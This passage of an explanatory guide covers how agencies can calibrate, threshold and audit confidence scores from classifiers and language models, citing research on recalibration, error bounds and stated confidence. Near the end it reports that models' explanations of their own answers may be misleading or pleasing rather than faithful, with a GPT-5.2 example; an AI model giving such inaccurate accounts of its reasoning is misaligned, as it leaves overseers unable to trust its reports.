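The scores of the invented predictions above would mislead an agency whose threshold is 0.90, despite their low ECE of 0.029. Suppose the agency chose 0.90 because an error costs ten times as much as a review. Predictions scored around 0.90 are wrong a quarter of the time, rather than the tenth that the score implies, so accepting one costs 2.5 times as much on average as reviewing it.

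The average error rate may not reveal the problem either. If the agency accepted every prediction scored above 0.80, 32 of the 800 accepted predictions would be wrong, which is 4.0 per cent, close to the 3.9 per cent expected from the scores. Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any bin when errors are dangerous. Here that gap is 0.15. For an agency with a fixed threshold, the gap just above and below that threshold matters most.

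A random sample may contain too few cases near the threshold. With 100 labelled cases in the middle bin, the 75 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. Reducing that to 3 points takes about 800 cases. The agency can reduce the labelling needed by drawing extra cases from around the threshold, provided it gives them proportionally less weight when it calculates figures for the whole workload.

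Very high thresholds raise a further difficulty, because many answers can share the top score. Brom tested Jev, a commercial model whose vendor states that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time". On Portuguese requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant, Jev gave 728 answers a score of 1.00, and 724 of them (99.45 per cent) were right. That is consistent with the score, since Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 up. But about three quarters of its answers scored 1.00, and no threshold can separate the safest of them from the rest.

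Errors in different groups can cancel out, just as errors in different bins can. If a system gives 500 reports in English and 500 in Spanish a score of 0.9, and is right on 98 per cent of the English ones and 82 per cent of the Spanish ones, the score is perfectly calibrated overall. On the Portuguese requests, Brom found that Laya, an open model, had an ECE after recalibration of 0.045 overall but 0.312 for requests about dates and times. Part of that gap comes from the bias in small samples, though Brom doubts that this explains a gap so large. Allahyar and colleagues report an ECE of 1.8 per cent for their model on language tasks and 7.5 per cent on knowledge tasks.

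Multicalibration means that scores are calibrated within every group and score band. An agency will rarely have enough labelled cases to check every combination, so it should start with the groups that have many cases near the threshold or would suffer most from errors.

### Recalibration

Temperature scaling divides every total by a number T before the model converts the totals into probabilities:

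P(y) = exp(z(y)/T) / Σ exp(z(k)/T)

In the "firefighter/paramedic" example, multiplying the totals by five raised the score from 0.60 to 0.88. A temperature of 5 brings it back to 0.60. The agency or its supplier tries different temperatures on labelled cases and keeps the one that gives the right answers the highest average log probability. A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence.

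*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0 for general-purpose language models that judge whether content is harmful. Temperature scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Brom needed a temperature of 0.40 for an underconfident version of Laya, and the model's ECE on English requests fell from 0.232 to 0.022. Temperature scaling may worsen calibration in a system that is already well calibrated. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of models that label images pixel by pixel, it raised one model's ECE from 0.035 to 0.043. The agency should therefore test the new scores on labelled cases that were not used to choose T.

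Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to the labelled cases and converts a raw score z into

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b))).

The number *a* stretches or compresses the scores, much as a temperature does, and *b* moves them all up or down. The method also works for support vector machines, whose raw scores are not probabilities.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the raw score rises. Suppose 100 predictions scored 0.70 are right 80 per cent of the time, and 100 scored 0.80 are right 70 per cent of the time. Isotonic regression gives both groups 0.75. It can follow almost any rising pattern, but the ties it creates leave fewer places to put a threshold. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applied it to the confidence figures that eleven small language models output as text on two sets of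 questions. Isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct values from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one. Platt scaling kept every value distinct.

Zollo and colleagues use isotonic regression without labelled cases, by fitting scores to how often a second answer from the same model agrees with the first. Their mathematical guarantee covers only agreement. If a model's two answers agree 90 per cent of the time at a given score, but the model is right 70 per cent of the time, the method will turn that score into 0.90. They report that the method brought scores closer to actual accuracy in their experiments, but an agency needs labels to find out whether it does the same on the agency's own cases.

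### How recalibration affects a fixed threshold

The next table shows five invented yes-or-no predictions before and after scaling with a temperature of 2. The threshold is 0.90 throughout.

| Case | Score before | Outcome | Score after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | accepted | 0.91 | accepted |
| 2 | 0.97 | accepted | 0.85 | referred |
| 3 | 0.95 | accepted | 0.81 | referred |
| 4 | 0.92 | accepted | 0.77 | referred |
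| 5 | 0.85 | referred | 0.70 | referred |

The ranking is the same, but the agency now accepts one case where it used to accept four. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A score of 0.90 therefore becomes 0.75, because its odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. A threshold of 0.75 on the new scores accepts the same cases as a threshold of 0.90 on the old ones.

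The right threshold depends on why the agency chose 0.90. If it compared the costs of errors and reviews, it should keep 0.90, because the new scores show that it has been accepting cases with a 25 per cent chance of error. If it chose 0.90 to match its reviewers' capacity, it should move to 0.75.

In *SECURE-AI* (2026), a cough detector's threshold stayed at 0.7 after temperature scaling. The detector then missed many real coughs that scored below the threshold, until its developers lowered the threshold to 0.54. The effect was more extreme in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), where the best temperature for a language model's stated confidence on medical questions was about 47.9. That temperature squeezed scores between 0.5 and 1 into a range from about 0.50 to 0.62, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted nothing.

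When there are more than two possible answers, temperature scaling can change how cases rank as well as their scores. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) limits its claim of an unchanged ranking to two options. For example, one report might have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two codes, and another might have 0.55 for one code and 0.045 for each of ten others. A temperature of 0.5 raises the top scores to 0.69 and 0.94, which reverses their order. An agency with hundreds of codes should measure its error rate and coverage again after temperature scaling, because there may be no new threshold that accepts the same cases as before.

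Shen proved in 2026 that temperature scaling, applied directly to a model's stated confidence, cannot calibrate some scores. The method raises the odds to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. Odds above 1 to 1 stay above 1 to 1 at any temperature, so a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5. If a model always states more than 0.5 but is right less than half the time, its ECE stays above 0.5 minus its accuracy, and a threshold of 0.5 or lower will still accept every case.

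This limit affected eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set in Shen's experiments. One model was right on 22.4 per cent of questions, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.276, and the best temperature left it at 0.283. Platt scaling avoids the limit because b can lower every score. For another model, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. But that model was right only about a quarter of the time and its AUROC was 0.516, so its recalibrated score was nearly as useless for choosing cases as score C.

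Shen also proved that converting scores with any strictly increasing function does not change the available combinations of coverage and error rate. An agency that cannot find a threshold with 6 per cent error on the old scores will not find one on the new scores either.

### How many labelled cases an error limit requires

The agency can check its error limit without assuming anything about calibration. It draws a random sample of accepted cases, has experts label them and counts the errors. Suppose the limit is 6 per cent, the most that the US Census Bureau now allows its clerks. If the true error rate were 6 per cent, each sampled case would be right with a probability of 0.94, and the chance of finding no errors in n cases would be

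0.94ⁿ.

If the true error rate is 6 per cent or more, the chance of finding no errors is at most 5.1 per cent in 48 accepted cases and 4.8 per cent in 49. Zero errors in 49 accepted cases therefore supports "at most 6 per cent" with 95 per cent confidence. For a limit of 1 per cent, the agency needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 cases without an error.

When the sample contains k errors, the upper bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a 5 per cent chance:

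Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, where the sum runs from j = 0 to k.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. Statisticians call the result a Clopper–Pearson bound. With 4 errors in 100 accepted cases, b is about 8.9 per cent. The observed rate of 4 per cent is well under the limit, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 6 per cent. A sample of 150 accepted cases with 4 errors would be large enough to rule that out.

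| Errors found | Accepted cases needed for "at most 6%" | Accepted cases needed for "at most 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 299 |
| 1 | 78 | 473 |
| 2 | 103 | 628 |
| 4 | 150 | 913 |

Only accepted cases count towards these numbers. If the agency samples from all its cases and accepts half of them, it needs about 600 labels to get 299 accepted ones. To support the same limit separately for English and Spanish reports, it needs the full number of accepted cases for each language.

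The confidence figure describes how often the method would lead the agency to a wrong conclusion over many samples. To state a probability that the error rate is below the limit, the agency needs a prior, an assumption about how likely each rate was before it saw the data. Brom gives the sample sizes for a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. When the sample contains no errors, each size is one case smaller than the confidence method requires, so 298 cases are enough for a 1 per cent limit.

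The bound also assumes that the experts are right. If they disagree as often as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' experts did, a limit of 1 per cent means little unless the agency first decides how they should resolve disagreements.

### Choosing a threshold on the same sample

These sample sizes apply to one threshold that the agency fixed before it saw the labels. Agencies often try many thresholds on one sample and choose the lowest that seems to meet the limit. Suppose twenty thresholds all have true error rates just above the limit, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64 per cent of the time. Thresholds tested on one sample share many cases, so the actual chance is lower, but it can be well above 5 per cent. An agency that keeps adding cases until the bound meets the limit also raises its chance of passing by luck.

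Choosing a threshold by the observed error rate alone is worse still. Brom treated 2,000 labelled requests as the whole population and repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 from them. For each sample, he found the lowest threshold at which the observed accuracy reached the target, then checked it on the whole population. When the target was hard enough to matter, the true accuracy fell short for 39 to 53 per cent of samples. This is to be expected, because the search stops where the observed accuracy only just reaches the target, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it.

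The simplest correction is to divide the allowance for bad luck among the thresholds. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* sets the allowance at 10 per cent, fixes 19 thresholds in advance, and tests each one at a nineteenth of the allowance.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the number of tests with a binary search. Their procedure sorts the m labelled cases by score and starts with a threshold in the middle. It calculates the upper bound on the error rate among the cases above that threshold. If the bound is under the limit, the procedure tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one, halving the range each time. The search takes about log₂ m steps, so each step gets the total allowance divided by log₂ m, rounded up. For 1,000 cases that means ten tests at 0.5 per cent each instead of one at 5 per cent. The correction raises the number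 of accepted cases needed even when there are no errors:

| Number of thresholds tested | "At most 6%", no errors | "At most 1%", no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 299 |
| 10, by binary search | 86 | 528 |
| 20, fixed in advance | 97 | 597 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 labelled cases to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. They allowed a 0.1 per cent chance that the error rate on accepted images would exceed the chosen limit. The network was wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time when it accepted every image. With a limit of 1 per cent, it accepted 78.6 per cent of the test images and got 0.92 per cent of those wrong. With a limit of 5 per cent, it accepted 96.0 per cent and got 4.9 per cent of those wrong.

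The Learn then Test method starts with the strictest threshold that has enough cases to test, moves down one threshold at a time, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5 per cent allowance, rather than a share of it, because the agency can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes. That happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

These protections reduce coverage, as Brom's results for Jev on English requests show. The target was at least 99 per cent accuracy among accepted cases.

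| Method | Samples for which the target was missed | Accepted per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy alone | 48.7% | 880 |
| Learn then Test | 1.7% | 447 |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure | 0.4% | 128 |

The loss was much smaller for a version of Laya that Brom had trained on Portuguese requests. For that version, the three methods accepted 953, 851 and 776 cases per 1,000. Learn then Test does not always accept more cases than Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search. For another version of Laya with a target of 95 per cent, it accepted 471 per 1,000 and the binary search accepted 694, because Learn then Test stops lowering the threshold after a single failure, even at a strict threshold. Choosing by observed accuracy missed the target more often than the 5 per cent allowance in 147 of 190 evaluations, while Learn then Test did so in none.

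With few labels, a careful method may approve no threshold. Shen used 200 labelled questions for each combination of model and question set, and divided the allowed chance of wrongly approving a threshold among all the thresholds tested. Three of the 22 combinations qualified at a limit of 20 per cent error, and none did at 10 per cent. Even the best model, which was wrong on 8.2 per cent of the test questions, failed at the 10 per cent limit because the sample was small. With 16 errors in 200 cases, or 8 per cent, the upper bound on the error rate is about 12 per cent, even before the correction for trying many thresholds. If no threshold is approved, the agency has to collect more labels, accept a looser limit or refer every case.

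### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the average loss instead of the chance of breaking a limit. Suppose the loss is 1 when the agency accepts a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise, including when it refers the case. With n labelled cases, let E be the number that the agency would accept and get wrong at a given threshold. The agency chooses the lowest threshold at which

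(E + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next case, whose answer nobody knows yet, by counting it as an error. With 1,000 labelled cases and a limit of 3 per cent, the agency can allow 29 errors.

This limit is on errors as a share of all cases, not just accepted ones. If the agency accepts half of the cases, 29 errors among 500 accepted cases is 5.8 per cent, and if it accepts a quarter, the same 29 errors are 11.6 per cent of accepted cases. The method cannot limit the accepted-case error rate directly, because its proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, and this rate sometimes does. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise, the method can exceed its limit by almost any margin. Two later papers, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone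 Losses* (2026), deal with such losses.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) describes a two-stage method. The system first decides whether to accept a case. If it does, it gives a set of possible answers large enough to keep the average loss on accepted cases under the limit. The proof requires the system to treat the new case in the same way as the labelled ones, so it fails if the system sets the acceptance threshold from the labelled cases alone. Xu and colleagues restore the guarantee by including the new case's score when they set the threshold, which means recalculating the threshold for every new case. They also offer a faster, slightly more cautious version that reuses one threshold.

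Conformal risk control can treat some errors as worse than others. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured how far a wrong answer was from the right one in a tree of categories. A statistical agency could likewise treat a wrong code from the right occupational group as a smaller error than one from an unrelated group. The sets of answers could also help reviewers, who would receive "firefighter or paramedic" instead of one doubtful code.

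The method needs fewer labels because its guarantee is weaker. With no errors, 99 cases are enough for a limit of 1 per cent, compared with 299 for the binomial bound. The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the agency might have drawn, so the sample it did draw may produce a threshold at which the error rate exceeds the limit. When Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10 per cent on the share of tumour pixels a model missed, the average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Many of the individual splits must have exceeded 10 per cent. An agency that has promised to stay under a limit with the threshold it actually uses should choose the binomial bound.

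### The assumption that future cases resemble the sample

All these guarantees assume that the labelled cases and the future ones come from the same population. The binomial methods require independent random draws from it. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. A sample of the easiest cases to label meets neither condition, and neither does a sample from one region if the agency uses the threshold nationwide.

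A threshold can fail badly when it is used on cases that differ from those used to choose it. Shen chose thresholds for a 20 per cent error limit on school science questions, then applied them to questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Before recalibration, all five models he tested exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Brom chose a threshold for Jev on English requests with a target of 95 per cent accuracy, but it met that target in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

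Even new cases of the same general kind can differ enough from the original data that a guarantee no longer holds. Brom tried the careful methods on two sets of about 3,000 new requests each, both from outside the original data. The methods met the target in four of six tests, and Learn then Test was among those that failed. An agency should therefore label a fresh sample of its own incoming cases before it relies on a supplier's guarantee.

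## Using confidence figures stated by language models

A language model's answer is only text, so an agency that uses one to classify cases has to decide how to get a confidence score. If the agency can see token probabilities, it can calculate a score from them. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer and divides each by their sum. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.08, the score for "yes" is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90.

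The probability a model assigns to its answer is a poor measure of confidence when the model reasons in writing first. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has written that the answer should be C, that statement heavily biases the probability of "C" as its final answer. The score then mostly reflects that statement, however doubtful the earlier reasoning was.

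The agency can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that requests a whole number from 0 to 100 and defines 100 as certainty and 25 as a random guess among four options. The agency can instead measure how often the model's repeated answers to the same question agree, or train a separate estimator, a small statistical model that predicts from the question and the answer whether the answer is right.

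Many suppliers offer only a text interface, which returns the answer without token probabilities. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models, seven of which did not provide token probabilities. An agency that runs an open model itself, as the US Census Bureau does with Llama, can read the probabilities directly. The other methods all work through a text interface. Zollo and colleagues built an estimator that reads the model's internal state, but they also tested a version that needs only text. It passes the question and answer through a second, open model and makes its prediction from the result.

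They compared these methods on nine open reasoning models. The table gives averages over their 36 combinations of model and dataset.

| Source of the score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Estimator using text only | 0.083 | 0.705 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.090 | 0.836 |

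The ECE column favors the estimator because Zollo and colleagues recalibrated its scores but not the others. AUROC is the fairer comparison, and agreement scores much higher on it. But an agency with 10,000 cases a month would need a million extra responses each month to measure agreement the same way, while the estimator, once trained, needs one response per case.

Zollo and colleagues found that stated confidence did worse than token probabilities for the whole response, even though they chose the best of ten prompts for stated confidence. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, however, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. Neither result shows which score will be better for another model and another kind of case.

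### Few usable thresholds

Language models often state their confidence in round numbers. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, multiples of 5 per cent made up 91.4 per cent of the figures from ordinary chat models and all of those from GPT-4o. The share was 61.1 per cent for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 18 per cent, about what would be expected if whole percentages were picked at random.

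Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases a month, its reviewers can handle 2,000, and the model's figures fall as follows (all invented):

| Stated confidence | Cases | Referred with the threshold at this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5,800 | 4,200 |
| 0.90 | 1,700 | 2,500 |
| 0.85 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| 0.80 or lower | 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 |

No threshold refers exactly the 2,000 cases that reviewers have time for. A threshold of 0.90 refers 2,500, and one of 0.85 refers 1,200. Thresholds of 0.91, 0.93 and 0.95 all accept the same cases, so raising the threshold from 0.91 to 0.95, as a supplier might offer to do, would have no effect. The agency could set the threshold at 0.85 and also send reviewers a random 800 of the 1,300 cases scored exactly 0.85, but the score would not help it choose among them.

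Sun and colleagues measured how common this is. They put three sets of yes-or-no questions to nine models, which gave 25 usable combinations of model and question set, and counted the distinct values that a threshold could separate. Stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values in each combination, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58 per cent of cases shared a single value. GPT-4o mini used only two values on one set of questions.

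Recalibration cannot separate these tied cases. When Sun and colleagues asked the models for three decimal places, the figures became worse at separating yes cases from no cases in all six combinations they tried. In one combination, the measure of separation fell from 0.936 to 0.580, below the roughly 0.62 that random scores would get.

Combining several answers produces finer scores. Sun and colleagues wrote ten narrower yes-or-no questions for each dataset, such as whether two sentences share much of their wording, and asked the model each one separately, which takes ten calls per case. They then used labelled cases to fit a logistic regression that combined the ten replies. The median number of usable values rose from 6 to 228, and the share of cases in the largest tied group fell from 58 to 3 per cent.

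Finer scores did not always separate yes from no better than stated confidence did. The combined score did so in only 4 of the 25 combinations, and a version based on ten paraphrases of the original question did so in 9. The gains were mostly in models that were right less than about 85 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that stated confidence ranks cases surprisingly well, but their measure seems to rate coarse scores too highly. GPT-5 nano gave practically every case the same figure, which cannot rank cases, yet it got 0.81 to 0.83 on this measure, where random scores should get 0.62 to 0.66. The finer scores may therefore have lost some of these comparisons because of the measure.

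Token probabilities present a different problem because most are close to 1. For the two models that provided them, 65 to 94 per cent of cases scored above 0.99, and Sun and colleagues tried thresholds about 0.005 apart, which was too coarse to separate those cases. Temperature scaling spread the scores out without changing their ranking, and the share of GPT-4o mini's cases that could be accepted at 5 per cent error rose from a range of 0 to 5 per cent to one of 63 to 75 per cent. An agency could get the same result without rescaling by setting a threshold such as 0.9993. This requires the full figures, so the agency should ask its supplier not to round them.

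### Stated confidence and accuracy

ffrench-Constant and colleagues' benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that models cannot learn them in training. A quarter are about moving objects, a quarter need precise arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times.

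Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25 per cent confidence gets an average Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that. This baseline is a little misleading because a model that is right more often can justifiably state higher confidence. The last column of the table below therefore gives a second comparison, the Brier score a model would get if it stated its own overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as with score C in the twenty-case example. This is calculated as accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

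| | Right | Brier score | Brier score with one constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 fell just short of the random baseline, but its confidence figures were more informative than a constant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were no more informative than a constant, at least before recalibration. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, did worst of all. Its accuracy hardly rose with its stated confidence, so recalibration could correct the figures, but they would still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and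 a minute per question.

GPT-5 nano gave no usable answer 18.7 per cent of the time, and across all models many such failures were refusals to quote copyrighted text. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored all responses without a usable answer as random guesses at 25 per cent. An agency would have to refer such cases, and should count them when calculating coverage.

Michael and colleagues published their analysis plan before they began, which limits the scope for picking favourable results. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, but their accuracy averaged 79 per cent. This 9-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions, and the results on LifeEval, the set they designed, show this.

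LifeEval gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the real probability from US life tables, so they could vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. For guesses within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2 per cent, while the real probability was 9.6 per cent. For guesses within twenty years, they stated 80.5 per cent, while the real probability was 92.0 per cent.

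The models' confidence moved in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, which also occurs in people. It was much weaker in the reasoning models, whose average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Shen found an extreme form in small models, whose median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on every set of questions, whether they were right 25% or 90% of the time. Larger models looked better calibrated only because their accuracy had risen closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed.

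A threshold that an agency has tested on routine cases will let through more errors than expected when the cases get harder.

Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3. The reports all give results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none gives calibration results. OpenAI's GPT-4 report did, and it documented how training on human feedback affected calibration, but the company's later reports did not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review as illustrative and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. Even a published figure would measure calibration on the developer's questions and prompt, not the agency's.

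### Sorting with a badly calibrated figure

A confidence figure can be far too high and still help an agency rank cases. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. The model gave each problem a probability of success and then worked on them for up to three weeks. The researchers removed thirteen problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or their statements were defective. The model solved nine of the remaining 87.

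Its mean stated probability was 0.617 and its success rate was 0.103. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 0.5 every time. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher figure than an unsolved one about 71 per cent of the time. The results by threshold, worked out from the paper's figures for each band of scores, are as follows:

| Threshold | Problems at or above it | Mean stated probability | Solved | Share solved |
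|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 87 | 0.62 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 45 | 0.70 | 7 | 16% |
| 0.70 | 26 | 0.76 | 6 | 23% |
| 0.80 | 9 | 0.83 | 3 | 33% |

Someone who set the threshold at 0.80 and read it as a probability would expect at least four successes in five but get one in three. No threshold in the table brings the error rate close to a normal limit, and the only problem that scored 0.90 went unsolved. If these had been an agency's predictions, the agency would have had to review every group of them before accepting any.

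The ranking was still useful for deciding where to spend effort. A mathematician with time for nine problems would expect about one success from choosing at random, but would have had three from the top nine on the list. An agency with a backlog could similarly use such a figure to decide which cases reviewers see first. To use it for accepting predictions, the agency would need to recalibrate it on labelled cases, and might then find that no case qualifies.

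Nine successes are too few to measure ranking ability precisely. By a standard approximation, the margin of error on the AUROC is about 0.2 either way, so the true value could be only slightly above 0.5. Five of the nine successes also came from two groups of linked problems, which weakens the evidence further. The model chose the problems itself, and anyone who picks problems they expect to solve will tend to include ones whose difficulty they have underestimated. The figures were also forecasts of whether the model would find an answer, whereas an agency usually wants to know whether an answer it already has is right.

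### The model's account of its own figure

Suppose a model assigns an occupation code to a job description and states a confidence of 0.90. When asked how it reached that figure, it writes that it compared the description with the official definitions and took off ten points because the job title was ambiguous. The model wrote this explanation after the number, so the explanation cannot have produced the number, and the model may never have deducted ten points. If the model writes its reasons first, they can affect the number, but they may still leave out whatever affected it most.

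*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about where a model's stated confidence comes from. It examines whether a model works out its confidence when someone asks for it or has already done so while answering. The researchers studied three open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose internal values they could read and change. A language model processes text in order, so its internal state at the line break just after an answer cannot depend on a request that comes later.

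They copied the internal state at that line break from a case with low stated confidence into a case with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and the answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two cases with similar confidence had much less effect, so the internal state at the line break carried information about confidence, not just the content of the answer. In another experiment, they erased the model's information about its answer, and its stated confidence dropped to the lowest category. Restoring the internal state at the line break partly reversed the drop.

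Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. The stored information also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. These findings are a good reason not to dismiss stated figures as invented on the spot. However, the restoration was only partial, so other processes probably contribute, and in the main experiments the researchers told the model not to reason in writing. They disclose that they all work for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma.

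Kumaran and colleagues found these stored values by intervening in the network. They did not ask the model to describe the values, and their results give no reason to think it could. The job-coding model's statements about definitions and deductions are generated separately, so an agency would need further evidence that they match the internal calculation.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations language models give of their own answers, argues that these explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that a model may produce a coherent but misleading one because of bias or a tendency to please the user. The same model can also give different explanations for the same input on different runs, so an auditor who asks twice may get two explanations of the same score. Asking for an explanation can even make the model's answers less accurate,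 so an agency that plans to ask for explanations should test its system with the request included.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a more favourable view. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models descriptions of people, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected a yes-or-no answer and an explanation for each. For 7,000 pairs of cases, five other models then predicted the original model's answer for a similar person who differed in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it.

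The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain is 9 / 30, or 30 per cent. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of their own workings that an outside observer lacks.

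In about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one such case, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes reversed, it chose to swerve.

These experiments tested explanations of answers, not of confidence figures, so they support the job-coding model's account only indirectly, but they do suggest a use for it. If the account gives an ambiguous job title as the reason for low confidence, the agency can replace the title with a clear one, run the case again several times and see whether the confidence rises. A rise would be evidence that the title affected the confidence, which the account alone could not provide. If the confidence does not rise, the account was wrong or incomplete.

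A documented procedure is a different kind of evidence because another person can repeat it and compare the results. For agreement between repeated answers, the document can specify the prompt, model version, settings, number of repeats and rule for deciding whether two answers match. For stated confidence, it can specify the prompt, the settings, how the software extracts the number and any recalibration. It needs to include the prompt's exact wording, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Even with this document, an institution cannot tell why the model wrote 90 rather than 80, and it needs labelled cases to check whether that number deserves any weight.

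The combined score that Sun and colleagues built from ten narrower questions goes further, because its final step is an explicit weighted sum. In two of their examples, GPT-4o mini's stated confidence implied a probability of 0.85 for yes. The sum lowered this to 0.09 in one example, which corrected a mistake, and to 0.13 in the other, which created one. Both reductions came mainly from high scores on the same few questions. An auditor can trace both results to particular questions and weights, but a model still writes the ten scores, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that the reasons logged beside them are faithful.

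## Asking the supplier how the score is calculated

An agency that buys its system usually sees only a prediction and a score, and has to ask the supplier for anything more. It should ask before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

### What to ask for

The agency needs to know what the score refers to. For example, the score from the US Census Bureau's older coder refers to whether a clerk would agree with the code, not whether the code is right. Another system's score might refer only to the broad occupational group. That system could get the group right 95 per cent of the time but the detailed code only 80 per cent (invented figures).

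Chemicals regulators have the same difficulty with quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a substance's properties from its chemical structure. The *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), guidance for these regulators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a model trained on how quickly a substance turns into something else, which is no use for a rule about how quickly the substance breaks down completely. With a precise definition of the event, the agency knows what its experts should label in a test, but the definition is not evidence that the score is accurate.

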